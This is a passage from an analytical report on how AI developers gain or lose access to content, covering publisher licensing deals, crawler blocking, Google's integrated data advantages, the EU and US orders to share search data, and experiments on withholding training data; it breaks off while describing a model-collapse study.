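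The table's News Corp entry is doubtful. According to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026), News Corp signed a three-year licence with Meta in March 2026. Its five-year OpenAI contract still had about three years to run, so either the exclusivity was narrower than the table implies or there was none. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also use the OpenAI deal as their example of exclusivity raising the price. OpenAI's $250 million over five years comes to $50 million a year, and Meta agreed to pay up to $50 million a year for a licence that plainly was not exclusive. Both figures are approximate, but they show no sign of a premium for exclusivity.

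Recent deals fit the same pattern. Davies reported at the end of November 2026 that Condé Nast, which already had a licence with OpenAI, had signed a multi-year one with Meta. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that AP, which had already sold to OpenAI and Google, licensed election data to Anthropic earlier that month.

| Owner | Developers with a reported licence | Reported by |
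|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Ehsan |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Meta | Media and the Machine; Davies |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Ehsan |
| Le Monde | OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas; Davies |
| Folha (Brazil) | Google, OpenAI | Tobitt |
| Shutterstock | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple | Media and the Machine |

A publisher can sell different things to different developers. AP licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023 and agreed in January 2025 to supply a real-time feed for Google's Gemini. Its deal with Anthropic covered polling data for Election Night, and the report of that deal does not mention race calls, results or the archive. All three developers are AP licensees, but only OpenAI is known to have licensed the archive.

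News Corp divided its holdings in a similar way. It licensed its newspapers to OpenAI and Meta, but the OpenAI contract left out the book publisher HarperCollins and the news database Factiva. HarperCollins then licensed non-fiction titles to Microsoft at $5,000 each. This resembles the data broker in Clavorà Braulin's thesis, which sells different information to each of two competitors.

Access also differs because publishers sue some AI companies and license content to others. CNN has licensed its content to Meta and is suing Perplexity. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Perplexity, while Amazon pays it $20 million to $25 million a year for the right to use its material in summaries and training. These differences don't require exclusivity clauses, and they may not last. Folha settled its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, and Kelly expects the Times to do the same.

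### Disney and OpenAI

The clearest exclusive term on record was in a deal that collapsed within four months. In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year licence that would let people use OpenAI's video generator Sora, and the image tool in ChatGPT, to depict more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told CNBC that the licence was exclusive for only one year, after which Disney could sign similar deals with other AI companies, according to RightsTech's *Disney’s OpenAI deal is exclusive for just one year*.

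The licence concerned what users could generate. Disney's announcement mentions no right to train on its films, and says the licence excludes actors' likenesses and voices. Exclusivity of this kind would have decided which company's product could lawfully draw Simba, but would have had almost no effect on which models can name Mufasa as Simba's father, since that fact appears widely on the open web.

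Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in warrants, with no cash licensing fee. An independent content owner paid in shares has some reason to favour the developer that issued them, so its incentives become slightly more like those of a company that owns both the content and the model.

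Disney and OpenAI never completed the deal. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, and a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) said no money had changed hands. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* also describes the partnership as never finalised.

Disney found other partners before the exclusive year would have ended. In August it agreed to let TikTok users make short videos that draw on its films and shows, according to CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*. In November it began working with Adobe on generative models tailored to Disney's properties, according to Manfredi (2026) in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*. If Disney keeps those models for its own studios, they will be more exclusive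 than anything it offered OpenAI.

### Reddit

Reddit, a discussion site with more than 25 billion posts, has sold its archive to more than one developer but kept most others out. Unlike YouTube and X, it does not belong to a company that develops large AI models, so its fees and disputes are partly visible.

In early 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $60 million a year for access to Reddit's data, including for training AI models. That summer, 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* found that searching Reddit through Bing, DuckDuckGo or Mojeek returned nothing from the previous week, although some older results remained. Kagi, a paid search engine, still worked because it buys part of its index from Google. An AI assistant that retrieved pages through one of the blocked engines would also have missed new Reddit posts.

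404 Media attributed the block to the AI deal. Reddit denied this, and said that some search engines would not make enforceable promises about how they would use its content, including for AI. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because even if Reddit never promised Google exclusivity, it required terms that Google had accepted and smaller search engines had not. 404 Media also wrote that only Google could then scrape Reddit for training, but OpenAI had signed a licence two months earlier.

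By 2026 Reddit's complaint was with Google itself. According to PPC Land, the Wall Street Journal reported on July 21 that Reddit, USA Today, Politico, The Economist, People Inc. and Reuters were reconsidering whether to keep working with Google. According to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*, the Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI as their contract neared its end. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its results, answer many users' questions before they click on anything.

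Reddit has confirmed the negotiation but not the threat. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was negotiating "just like any business should". Engadget's *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* quotes Steve Huffman, the chief executive, as saying that "the range of outcomes is wide". Jen Wong, the chief operating officer, said in an interview that Reddit was talking to its partners. The company announced no new licence with its results on July 30, and its shares fell 21% the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

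The sums make the threat believable. Google's fee comes to about $15 million a quarter, while *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports advertising revenue of $847 million for the third quarter of 2026. If AI summaries reduce Reddit's advertising revenue by even 2%, it loses more than the licence brings in. However, ending the licence would not necessarily bring back the visitors lost to AI summaries, and Reddit would also lose its remaining search traffic from Google if it broke with the company completely.

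Reddit has asked for more money and different terms. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it has proposed a price that rises as its posts become more important to AI answers, and an arrangement that would encourage Google's users to contribute to its forums. If people read the answer on Google and never visit the forum, fewer of them will write the posts that future models would be trained on. The second proposal addresses this problem, but a flat fee does not.

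If Google's licence lapsed while OpenAI's continued, OpenAI would have access that Google lacked, though neither contract was exclusive. Google's existing models would probably keep what they had learned from older posts, so the difference would appear first in answers about recent posts.

Reddit also planned to test a mode in the last quarter of 2026 that shows content only to logged-in users, partly to stop AI companies from scraping it, according to Vargas (2026) in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*. Licensed developers could still receive posts through a data feed, but unlicensed companies, researchers and archives that rely on public pages would lose access to them.

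### Blocked crawlers

Thousands of smaller sites have made the same choice with a few lines of text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains behind three widely used public training corpora. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5% of the text in C4, one of those corpora, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

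Sites often tell specific crawlers not to collect their pages, and Longpre and colleagues found that they restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than those of other companies. A developer with a less well-known crawler could therefore collect pages that OpenAI could not if it followed those instructions.

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao compared the two groups' robots.txt files and found that 60% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one. The share of reputable sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025.

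Suppose a crawler finds 90 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites of equal size, and every site that blocks any AI crawler blocks this one. About 36 reputable sites and 9 misinformation sites would remain, raising misinformation from 10% of the collection to 20%. This rough estimate is close to a worst case, because many sites block only some AI crawlers and developers filter what they collect. A developer with licences can also recover much of the blocked content. One that obeys robots.txt and cannot afford licences can only use filters to reduce the share of misinformation.

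Digiday reported, however, that most crawlers ignored robots.txt, which would put developers who obey it at a disadvantage. Blocking also does not remove copies that developers made earlier, so it affects new material far more than old.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for a large share of the internet, has begun blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, according to The Keyword. This is a stronger barrier than a request not to crawl, because Cloudflare's servers can refuse to send the page. As such barriers spread, access will depend less on whether developers honor those requests and more on their contracts.

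Google has had an advantage that doesn't come from licences, because its search and AI crawling overlap. A publisher that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews risked its position in ordinary search results. A newspaper could block a start-up's crawler without losing readers, but blocking Google's might drive away a large part of its readership. Many publishers therefore kept supplying Google's AI answers unpaid, while blocking companies that had less to offer them.

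That advantage may be shrinking. Britain's competition regulator has ordered Google to let publishers opt out without a penalty in search. Publishers also have less search traffic to protect. The Next Web reports that between June 2025 and June 2026, referrals from Google fell 23% at Politico, about 25% at CNN and more than 85% at Business Insider. Google says it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, and that its summaries spread them over a wider range of sites.

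Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports that some publishers that once refused all AI crawlers are reconsidering, because AI services now send them growing traffic and might pay them. Publishers often block crawlers as an opening position in a negotiation, so a survey of robots.txt files doesn't show whether a site wants to keep its content out of AI or is waiting for an offer.

### Marketplaces and collective licences

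Negotiating with thousands of sites one at a time would be slow for any developer and impossible for a small one. Several projects try to replace those negotiations with a posted price or a common contract. Cloudflare has tested Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site charge an AI crawler for access. ProRata and the Really Simple Licensing standard let publishers license their work collectively.

All of these are non-exclusive by design, so they should increase both models' coverage and the overlap between models. Their weakness is on the buyers' side. When the Columbia Journalism Review wrote about Really Simple Licensing, no major AI company had committed to honouring it. Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had not yet been paid. DPCMO, a Danish media body, has ended up suing OpenAI. A collective can offer one contract for a whole country's press, but it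 cannot make a developer sign if the developer believes the law already lets it use the content for free.

Mid-sized publishers have the most difficulty selling directly. Kelly observes that large publishers have lawyers and that small ones mostly want people to discover them, while those in between have neither advantage. Models could lose useful material as a result, such as a regional newspaper group's court and council reports. These would add more to a model's coverage than another national paper would, but no single report is valuable enough to justify a negotiation.

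The people who wrote the content often receive nothing from its sale. Only 7 of the 24 deals in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table pay the original creators. Journalists at Le Monde receive 25% of its AI revenue because their union bargained for it, and HarperCollins splits its fee equally with authors. Reddit's users, who wrote the content Reddit sells, get no share.

Small developers may gain less from posted prices than publishers do. Paying by the page suits retrieval systems, which need only a few pages per question, but training requires whole collections. At HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 a title, 10,000 books would cost $50 million, which a large company can afford but a university laboratory cannot. University laboratories therefore depend on free collections like Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and these collections lose material each time another site blocks crawlers.

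## Companies that own both the data and the model

Deal trackers cannot count the content that a developer gets from its own parent company. Much of the public information about such companies comes from regulators, who have examined Google most closely. On 9 December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened a formal investigation into Google's use of other people's content for AI. In *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the Commission says it is concerned that Google may impose unfair terms on publishers and creators, or give itself privileged access to their content and so disadvantage rival developers.

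### YouTube and the search crawler

YouTube's terms and policies give Google something close to an exclusive licence to train AI models on all the site's videos. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for various purposes, including training generative models. Google does not pay creators for this, and YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the videos.

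A creator can still license a video to another developer. But a rival that wanted a collection like YouTube's would need agreements with millions of people, and most of their videos are worth less than the paperwork would cost.

The effect on what models know depends on how much of YouTube's content exists elsewhere. A recording of a press conference adds little, because newspapers will have quoted it. A demonstration of how to repair an old loom may have no written equivalent. Suppose the open web holds 60 facts and YouTube holds 10 more. Google's model can then cover 70 facts and a rival's 60. If rivals could also train on YouTube, their models would cover 70 too. The models' combined coverage would still be 70, so only people who use a rival's model would benefit.

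Google's lead is probably smaller than this. Models often fail to learn facts that appear only once or twice, and a ban in a website's terms does not physically stop anyone from copying videos.

Google's other advantage is that publishers fear losing search traffic if they don't let it use their pages. The European Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages without adequate payment for AI Overviews and AI Mode, a separate tab that answers questions like a chatbot. It is also examining whether publishers can refuse this use without disappearing from Google Search.

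A publisher that refused on those terms would lose all its clicks from Google Search. PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices* cites research in which click-through rates fell by 34.5% to 54.6% when a summary appeared. A publisher that stayed would therefore keep about 45 to 66 of every 100 clicks it used to get from such searches, plus its clicks from searches that show no summary. It can be worse off because of AI Overviews and still have good reason to keep supplying them.

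A rival's crawler can read the same pages as Google's unless the publisher blocks it, so Google's advantage is limited to the share of the web that admits Google and refuses others. The robots.txt audits give a rough idea of that share. Longpre and colleagues found that 28% of the text from C4's most important sources was restricted. If Google could still read all of it, Google would have about 1.4 times as much of that text as a rival that obeyed the restrictions. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler. If those sites all blocked the same rival and admitted Google, Google could read 2.5 times as many reputable news sites as that rival.

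The higher figure is close to an upper limit, since many sites block only some AI crawlers. Both estimates are too high if some of the sites also restrict Google or if rivals have licensed the blocked content. They also count pages and sites rather than facts.

### The European investigation

The Commission is using the EU's long-standing ban on abusing a dominant position. Opening a case does not mean it has found a breach. Google responded that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever" (Chan, 2025, *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems*). The Commission has no deadline and can fine Google up to 10% of its annual global revenue.

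Remedies for the publisher and YouTube claims would affect models differently. The publisher claim concerns AI Overviews and AI Mode, which use publishers' content in answers. If publishers won a free choice over this use and many refused, Google's answers would lose those sources fairly quickly, but rivals would gain nothing directly. The YouTube claim concerns training. Giving rivals access to the videos would increase their models' coverage once they had trained on them, whereas merely making Google pay creators would not change any model's coverage.

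In the example with 70 facts, the outcomes look like this:

| Outcome for YouTube | Google's coverage | Rival's coverage | Joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms stay as they are | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Google pays creators, rivals stay barred | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Rivals may train too | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Nobody may train | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The last outcome would put the developers on equal terms by making Google's model worse. That could count as a success under competition law, although users would learn nothing new from it.

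The investigation has since turned to whether publishers now have a real choice. Google now lets publishers opt out of its AI search features, and the Commission has sent them a detailed questionnaire asking whether they plan to do so and what commercial factors affect their decision, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). A low opt-out rate may be hard to interpret, because publishers might be content with the arrangement or might fear that Google's users will read a competitor's summary instead.

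The Commission was still receiving evidence nearly a year after the case opened. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the groups submitted material about the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. In the United States, Penske Media filed a private antitrust suit in September 2025, alleging that Google coerces publishers into providing content for its AI systems.

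### X and Grok

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, merged with the social network X in March 2025. X's developer terms forbid third parties from training AI models on its content. The result resembles YouTube's arrangement, with one developer inside the company and the rest barred by contract. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, however, so the merger may have changed Grok's access less than it changed the ownership papers.

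It is much less clear that Grok knows more as a result. Posts on X are short, and reporters quote the important ones within minutes, so any model with a search tool can then find them. Grok's advantage should be largest in the first minutes of an event and for posts that nobody repeats. Even in those cases, access to more posts also brings in more rumours, and false posts don't add to Grok's knowledge.

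A direct test would ask Grok and its rivals the same questions about facts posted only on X. Running it with search off would show what Grok had learned in training, and repeating it with search on would show what live access added. A general test of current affairs could not show whether Grok scored higher because of its access to X, a better search engine or a larger model.

### The order to share search data in Europe

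Regulators have gone furthest with another kind of data that Google holds, its records of users' searches and clicks on results. There is a precedent for making a company share something that others can use without depleting it. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes a 1956 settlement that required the telephone company AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%.

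The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. Article 6(11) requires Google to give other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising users' personal data. Google had to comply from March 2024 and offered a dataset the day before the deadline.

Hardly anyone wanted the search data Google released. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google published it once a quarter, a full quarter late, so the average record was 4.5 months old. Google also included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed identical text within 13 months. The file had about 30 billion rows per quarter, but this rule removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, which are the ones a small search engine most needs help with. Such an engine can learn from its own users which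 page answers "weather Paris", but it may never see a particular question about tenancy law twice.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what Google must provide. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists users' queries, their language and type of device, the web addresses they saw, the position of each result and what users did with it. Google does not have to provide its algorithms, and it must leave out account information, search histories and the addresses of advertisements.

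| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots with search functions | Excluded | Eligible |
| Test for including a query | At least 30 people typed the same text | No rare terms and no unusual length |
| Location | Country | Smaller regions within a country |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as Google's own where feasible, but at least seven days |
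| Longest access | Three years | Five years |

To receive the data, a company must have offered search in the EU for two years or, if it is younger, have more than €50 million in investment. It must also average at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and pass an independent audit beforehand and every year afterwards. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that these conditions will exclude technically excellent newcomers with little money. The €50 million test is a strange way to help firms that lack an incumbent's resources, though it does keep shell companies away from sensitive data.

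### A price based on cost

Google wanted a price that reflected the data's value to its rivals. The Commission instead limited the price to the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital this requires. Google may add a further margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient is a very large search engine, but never for small and medium-sized companies.

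Recipients share the common costs, so a price based on cost can still be high if there are few recipients. If preparing the dataset cost €20 million, each search engine would pay €2 million towards it if ten had applied at the start, or €10 million if only two had.

A cost-based price also gives Google a stronger reason to withhold the data. In the earlier example with profits of 8, 5 and 7, an integrated owner that could charge its rival's full gain earned 9 by licensing its archive and 8 by keeping it. If the fee covers only the cost of sharing, the owner earns 7 by licensing, so it would withhold data it would otherwise have licensed willingly.

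Wolters Kluwer also argues that Google has a strong incentive to delay sharing the data or to degrade it, because licence income under the order is trivial to Google while better-informed rivals are a threat. The order also provides no temporary access while the parties settle the price.

The Commission's main safeguard is to prescribe, almost field by field, what Google must share. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, has pointed to a gap in the auditing. External auditors will check the recipients of the data, but *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nobody outside Google will audit the cost and filter figures it supplies. Those figures determine what rivals pay and how many queries are withheld from them.

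### Privacy limits and objections

Google has to anonymise the data in several steps. It removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, which breaks up each person's search history. At most three related queries can stay linked. It then deletes very long queries and any that contain terms used by fewer than 50 people, such as street addresses or passwords (PPC Land, *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*). Finally, Google makes details such as location less precise until each user shares the same location, device type and language with a group of at least 1,000 people. The draft had set this minimum at 50.

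These 1,000 people need not have typed the same query, so a question that only one person has ever asked can pass if all its words are common. This should make the new dataset much more useful than the old one, but it is also the main reason for concern. The filter checks each word separately, so it can miss a combination of common words that describes only one person's situation. In 2006 AOL released search logs without names, and journalists identified some users by reading their queries in sequence. Removing long sequences makes this much harder, but it does not help if a single query identifies the person.

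Desfontaines, a privacy expert who once led an anonymisation consulting team at Google and was later paid by the Commission to work on this case, says the chosen method meets the law's aims for both privacy and usefulness. Wolters Kluwer's commentator considers it a real improvement but doubts that it satisfies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The disagreement is partly legal, because the Commission relies on contracts and audits to reduce any risk that remains after the technical steps, and critics question whether data that needs such protection is really anonymous.

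Google says the EU order would make it share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymisation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google has a motive to stress the risk because it benefits from keeping the data, but the risk may still be real. *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from the industry-backed think tank CIPL, reports a survey of EU users in which 66% expected their search history to stay between them and the provider. In the same survey, 35% called sharing anonymised data acceptable and 36% called it unacceptable.

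Google appealed on 29 September and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Applicants could get the draft licence from 17 September, according to Google's page about the programme. Sharing must begin in January 2027 unless the court intervenes, so the order has not yet had time to improve any rival's answers.

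### The American order

A US court has ordered something similar under antitrust law. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, and he issued a remedy order in September 2025, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Google must share search data and search results with "qualified competitors", according to heise online's *Google fights monopoly ruling* (2026).

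In January 2026 Google appealed and asked the court to pause the data sharing. It argued that competitors would get its proprietary information and that winning the appeal later could not undo this, according to PC Gamer's *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to*. This is a serious argument for a pause, since rivals' engineers can't unlearn what they have seen. But delay also causes harm that a court can't easily reverse, because people settle on an assistant while the market is young. Google has since filed its appeal brief, in which it argues that Mehta made legal errors in the 2024 ruling.

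The American order depends on that ruling, so it could be overturned if Google wins. The European duty depends only on Google's status as a designated gatekeeper under the DMA, so a successful European appeal might change how Google must share data but leave the duty in place.

### Why search data does not open YouTube

Search logs record which pages people chose, but not the text or video on them. Suppose thousands of people search for how to replace a dishwasher seal and click on the same YouTube video. A rival that receives the logs may learn that this video is a good answer, but it learns nothing about how to replace the seal and still isn't allowed to train a model on the video.

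The order also bars recipients from using the logs to train general-purpose AI models, though they may use them to improve search, including the system that finds pages for a chatbot. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, wrote in May that the board had initially understood the draft to allow recipients to train any AI model on the data. The final version also requires recipients to test models before release to make sure they do not reproduce people's searches.

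The remedy can therefore raise a rival assistant's coverage only through retrieval. A chatbot that ranks pages better will find more of the facts it can already access. Its search engine can also use the logs to decide which websites to index first, and its developer might learn from them which publishers are worth paying. But knowing that readers like a newspaper does not give the chatbot access to its articles if the newspaper blocks its crawler. The filter also removes queries with rare words, so the data will be least helpful on obscure subjects, where a missing archive matters most.

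Shared logs might also make assistants more alike. A search engine that learns from the clicks of Google's users will tend to favour the pages that Google already ranks highly, because people mostly click on results near the top. The Commission forbids recipients to copy Google's results systematically, and the five-year limit gives them a reason to develop their own methods, but neither removes the bias from the clicks. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same blind spots. More competitors would reduce that risk only if they did not all use the same log to learn which sources are good.

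## Training experiments: withholding data and dividing it among models

Regulators and publishers often argue over access to an archive without knowing how much it would change a model. The most direct way to find out is to train two models that differ only in their training data and give both the same tests. Some researchers have withheld part of a corpus from one model, and others have divided a corpus among several models, which is closer to a market where each developer has its own archives.

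Some developers already withhold text from their models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes software that removes news outlets, digital magazines, ebook sites and scientific publishers from a training corpus to help the developer comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Leaving out sites that refuse crawlers

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by obeying robots.txt. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed the sites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the corpus's tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens, drawn from the full corpus for one model and from the reduced corpus for the other.

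Withholding data made almost no difference to average scores on ten tests of general knowledge and common sense. The model with the full corpus averaged 42.5%, the model with the reduced corpus 42.8%, and a third model, whose corpus also lacked 1,158 news publishers, 42.6%. The second model scored higher than the first only because of Winogrande, a test with two possible answers per question, on which they scored 57.5% and 52.2%, not far above guessing. Without that test, the model with the full corpus averaged 41.4% and the model with the reduced corpus 41.1%.

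Republication probably explains part of this. Before the removal, 0.354% of the documents in the corpus shared a run of about 50 words with a New York Times article, and afterwards 0.267% still did, because other sites had quoted or reprinted the paper. Some of those matches are only short quotations, so the figures overstate how much of the reporting survived. They still suggest that the open web repeats much of what a national newspaper publishes.

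The result was different for specialist subjects. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens from the reduced corpus, then continued training four versions of it for another 100 billion tokens. For one version they used only the reduced corpus, and for each of the other three they added back the largest refusing sites in one subject.

| Sites restored | Size of those sites | Subject of the test | Score without them | Score with them |
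|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1 billion tokens | Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| News | 1 billion tokens | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | 10 billion tokens | Biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medicine | 10 billion tokens | Public health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | 1.4 billion tokens | School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only medicine gained on both of its tests. The gains are small, but restoring unrelated sites moved the biomedical score by no more than 0.2 points, so the 1.6-point gain is probably more than noise. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the medical sites did not raise the biomedical score.

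The comparison is rather unfair to news sites. Fan and colleagues added each group of sites back to a corpus of about 4.5 trillion tokens in its natural proportion, so medical sites made up roughly 0.2% of the data in the final part of training and news sites 0.02%. With so little news data, scores might not change even if the articles were valuable.

A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles comes closer to measuring knowledge of one publisher's facts. With four options per question, guessing scores 25%. The model trained on the full corpus scored 28.9%, the one trained on the reduced corpus 27.5%, and the one trained without news publishers 27.3%. Scores on 1,000 questions can easily vary by a point or two, so these differences may be due to chance. The larger problem is that none of the three models had learned much about the articles, while OpenAI's far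 larger GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models this small have little capacity to memorise. Larger models retain rarer facts, so a commercial model could show a gap that does not appear at 1.5 billion weights.

### Training only on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) went much further and kept only text that is in the public domain or that its owners let anyone use, change and share. They collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, court decisions, Wikipedia, old books and transcripts of more than a million openly licensed YouTube videos. News from 20 small outlets makes up only about 0.04% of the text they used for training.

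They first trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The model with openly licensed text averaged 40.8%, against 43.7% for one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. Almost all of the gap comes from everyday knowledge:

| Test | Openly licensed text | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 29.5 | 29.1 |
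| School science (ARC) | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| What happens next in an everyday scene (HellaSwag) | 39.9 | 48.2 |
| Practical physical tasks (PIQA) | 65.8 | 73.4 |

HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport. The Common Pile has little of this text because hobby bloggers rarely add an open licence, whereas scientists often publish under one. Fan and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern because they removed medical publishers and kept the blogs. The subjects a model does worse on depend on whose text is missing, so neither experiment gives a general figure for how much withholding data reduces performance.

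Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7% on eleven tests, against 53.4% for Meta's first Llama model of the same size, which learned from a similar amount of largely unlicensed text. Two of those tests measure programming, where the openly licensed corpus is strong. On the other nine, Llama leads 59.9% to 58.9%. Training methods have also improved since Llama's release in 2023, so matching it does not prove that the missing text was worthless.

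The supply of data is also limited, so the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train on two trillion tokens. The resulting model averaged 57.4%, between Llama 2 at 55.8% and DeepSeek's comparable model at 58.8%. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 71.3% on the same tests.

### Archives in smaller languages

The open web probably repeats less of a newspaper's content when few people write in its language. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) tested this for Norwegian. Norway's government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. The National Library had digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the country's newspapers. The researchers trained one model with 7 billion weights on public text, and another on the same text plus the publishers' books and newspapers.

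The second model scored 6.73% higher on average over 28 tasks. The researchers then trained the first model further on particular kinds of text. Newspapers alone raised its score by 6.37%, and non-fiction books raised it by 3.22%. Fiction lowered it by 1.40% but made the model's writing more varied.

The advantage nearly vanished when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which already had extensive training, mostly in English. They suggest that extra text brings diminishing returns, or that Mistral's undisclosed corpus already contained similar material. After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new reading of their agreements, and the researchers could not release the original models. They removed about a billion words of the affected newspapers from the data and trained replacements, which performed about as well as the originals.

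The Swedish publisher Bonnier News has since tried something similar with its own archive. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued training an open Mistral model with 8 billion weights on 14.6 million Bonnier articles, mixed with some code, English and general Swedish text. They scored factual questions on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The version with the best factual recall scored 71.4 on a newspaper's general-knowledge quizzes, up from 60.1 before the extra training, and 42.2 on a separate set of facts about Sweden, up from 20.6. None of the outside models they tested scored above 25.2 on the Swedish facts. On seven general tasks in Swedish, the average fell from 58.7 to 57.4.

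This looks like a large difference in what models know, and Bonnier is keeping both the data and the model to itself. But the experiment didn't include a model trained for equally long on ordinary Swedish text, so some of the gain might not be due to the archive. Borggren and colleagues found that adding general Swedish text raised quiz scores, probably because the text included Wikipedia. In a trial with a smaller model, training on the archive alone lowered the average score on their editorial tasks from 39.7 to 37.0. The Norwegian study did include a comparison with ordinary text, and found far less benefit when training started from an already trained model.

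Even so, the small fall on the general tasks gives no hint that the same model had doubled its score on facts about Sweden.

### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

The withholding experiments compare one model with another, but in a real market several models publish text that later models learn from. If a model trains on its own output, its mistakes enter its training data, and rare facts drop out because the model seldom generates them. Over several rounds its output becomes narrower and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues formalised the idea and demonstrated it in a small language model. Later writers warned of knowledge collapse, in which the ideas available to society also narrow. However, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the diversity of claims from 27 models had risen over three years.

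Earlier work mostly studied single models and tried to protect them from knowledge collapse with fresh human text or better filtering. Hodel and West (2025) asked in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* whether dividing the data among several models would also help.

They scored models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

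perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

### Dividing one corpus among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models

The main experiment worked as follows:

1. Hodel and West made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights that had already learned from a large general corpus.
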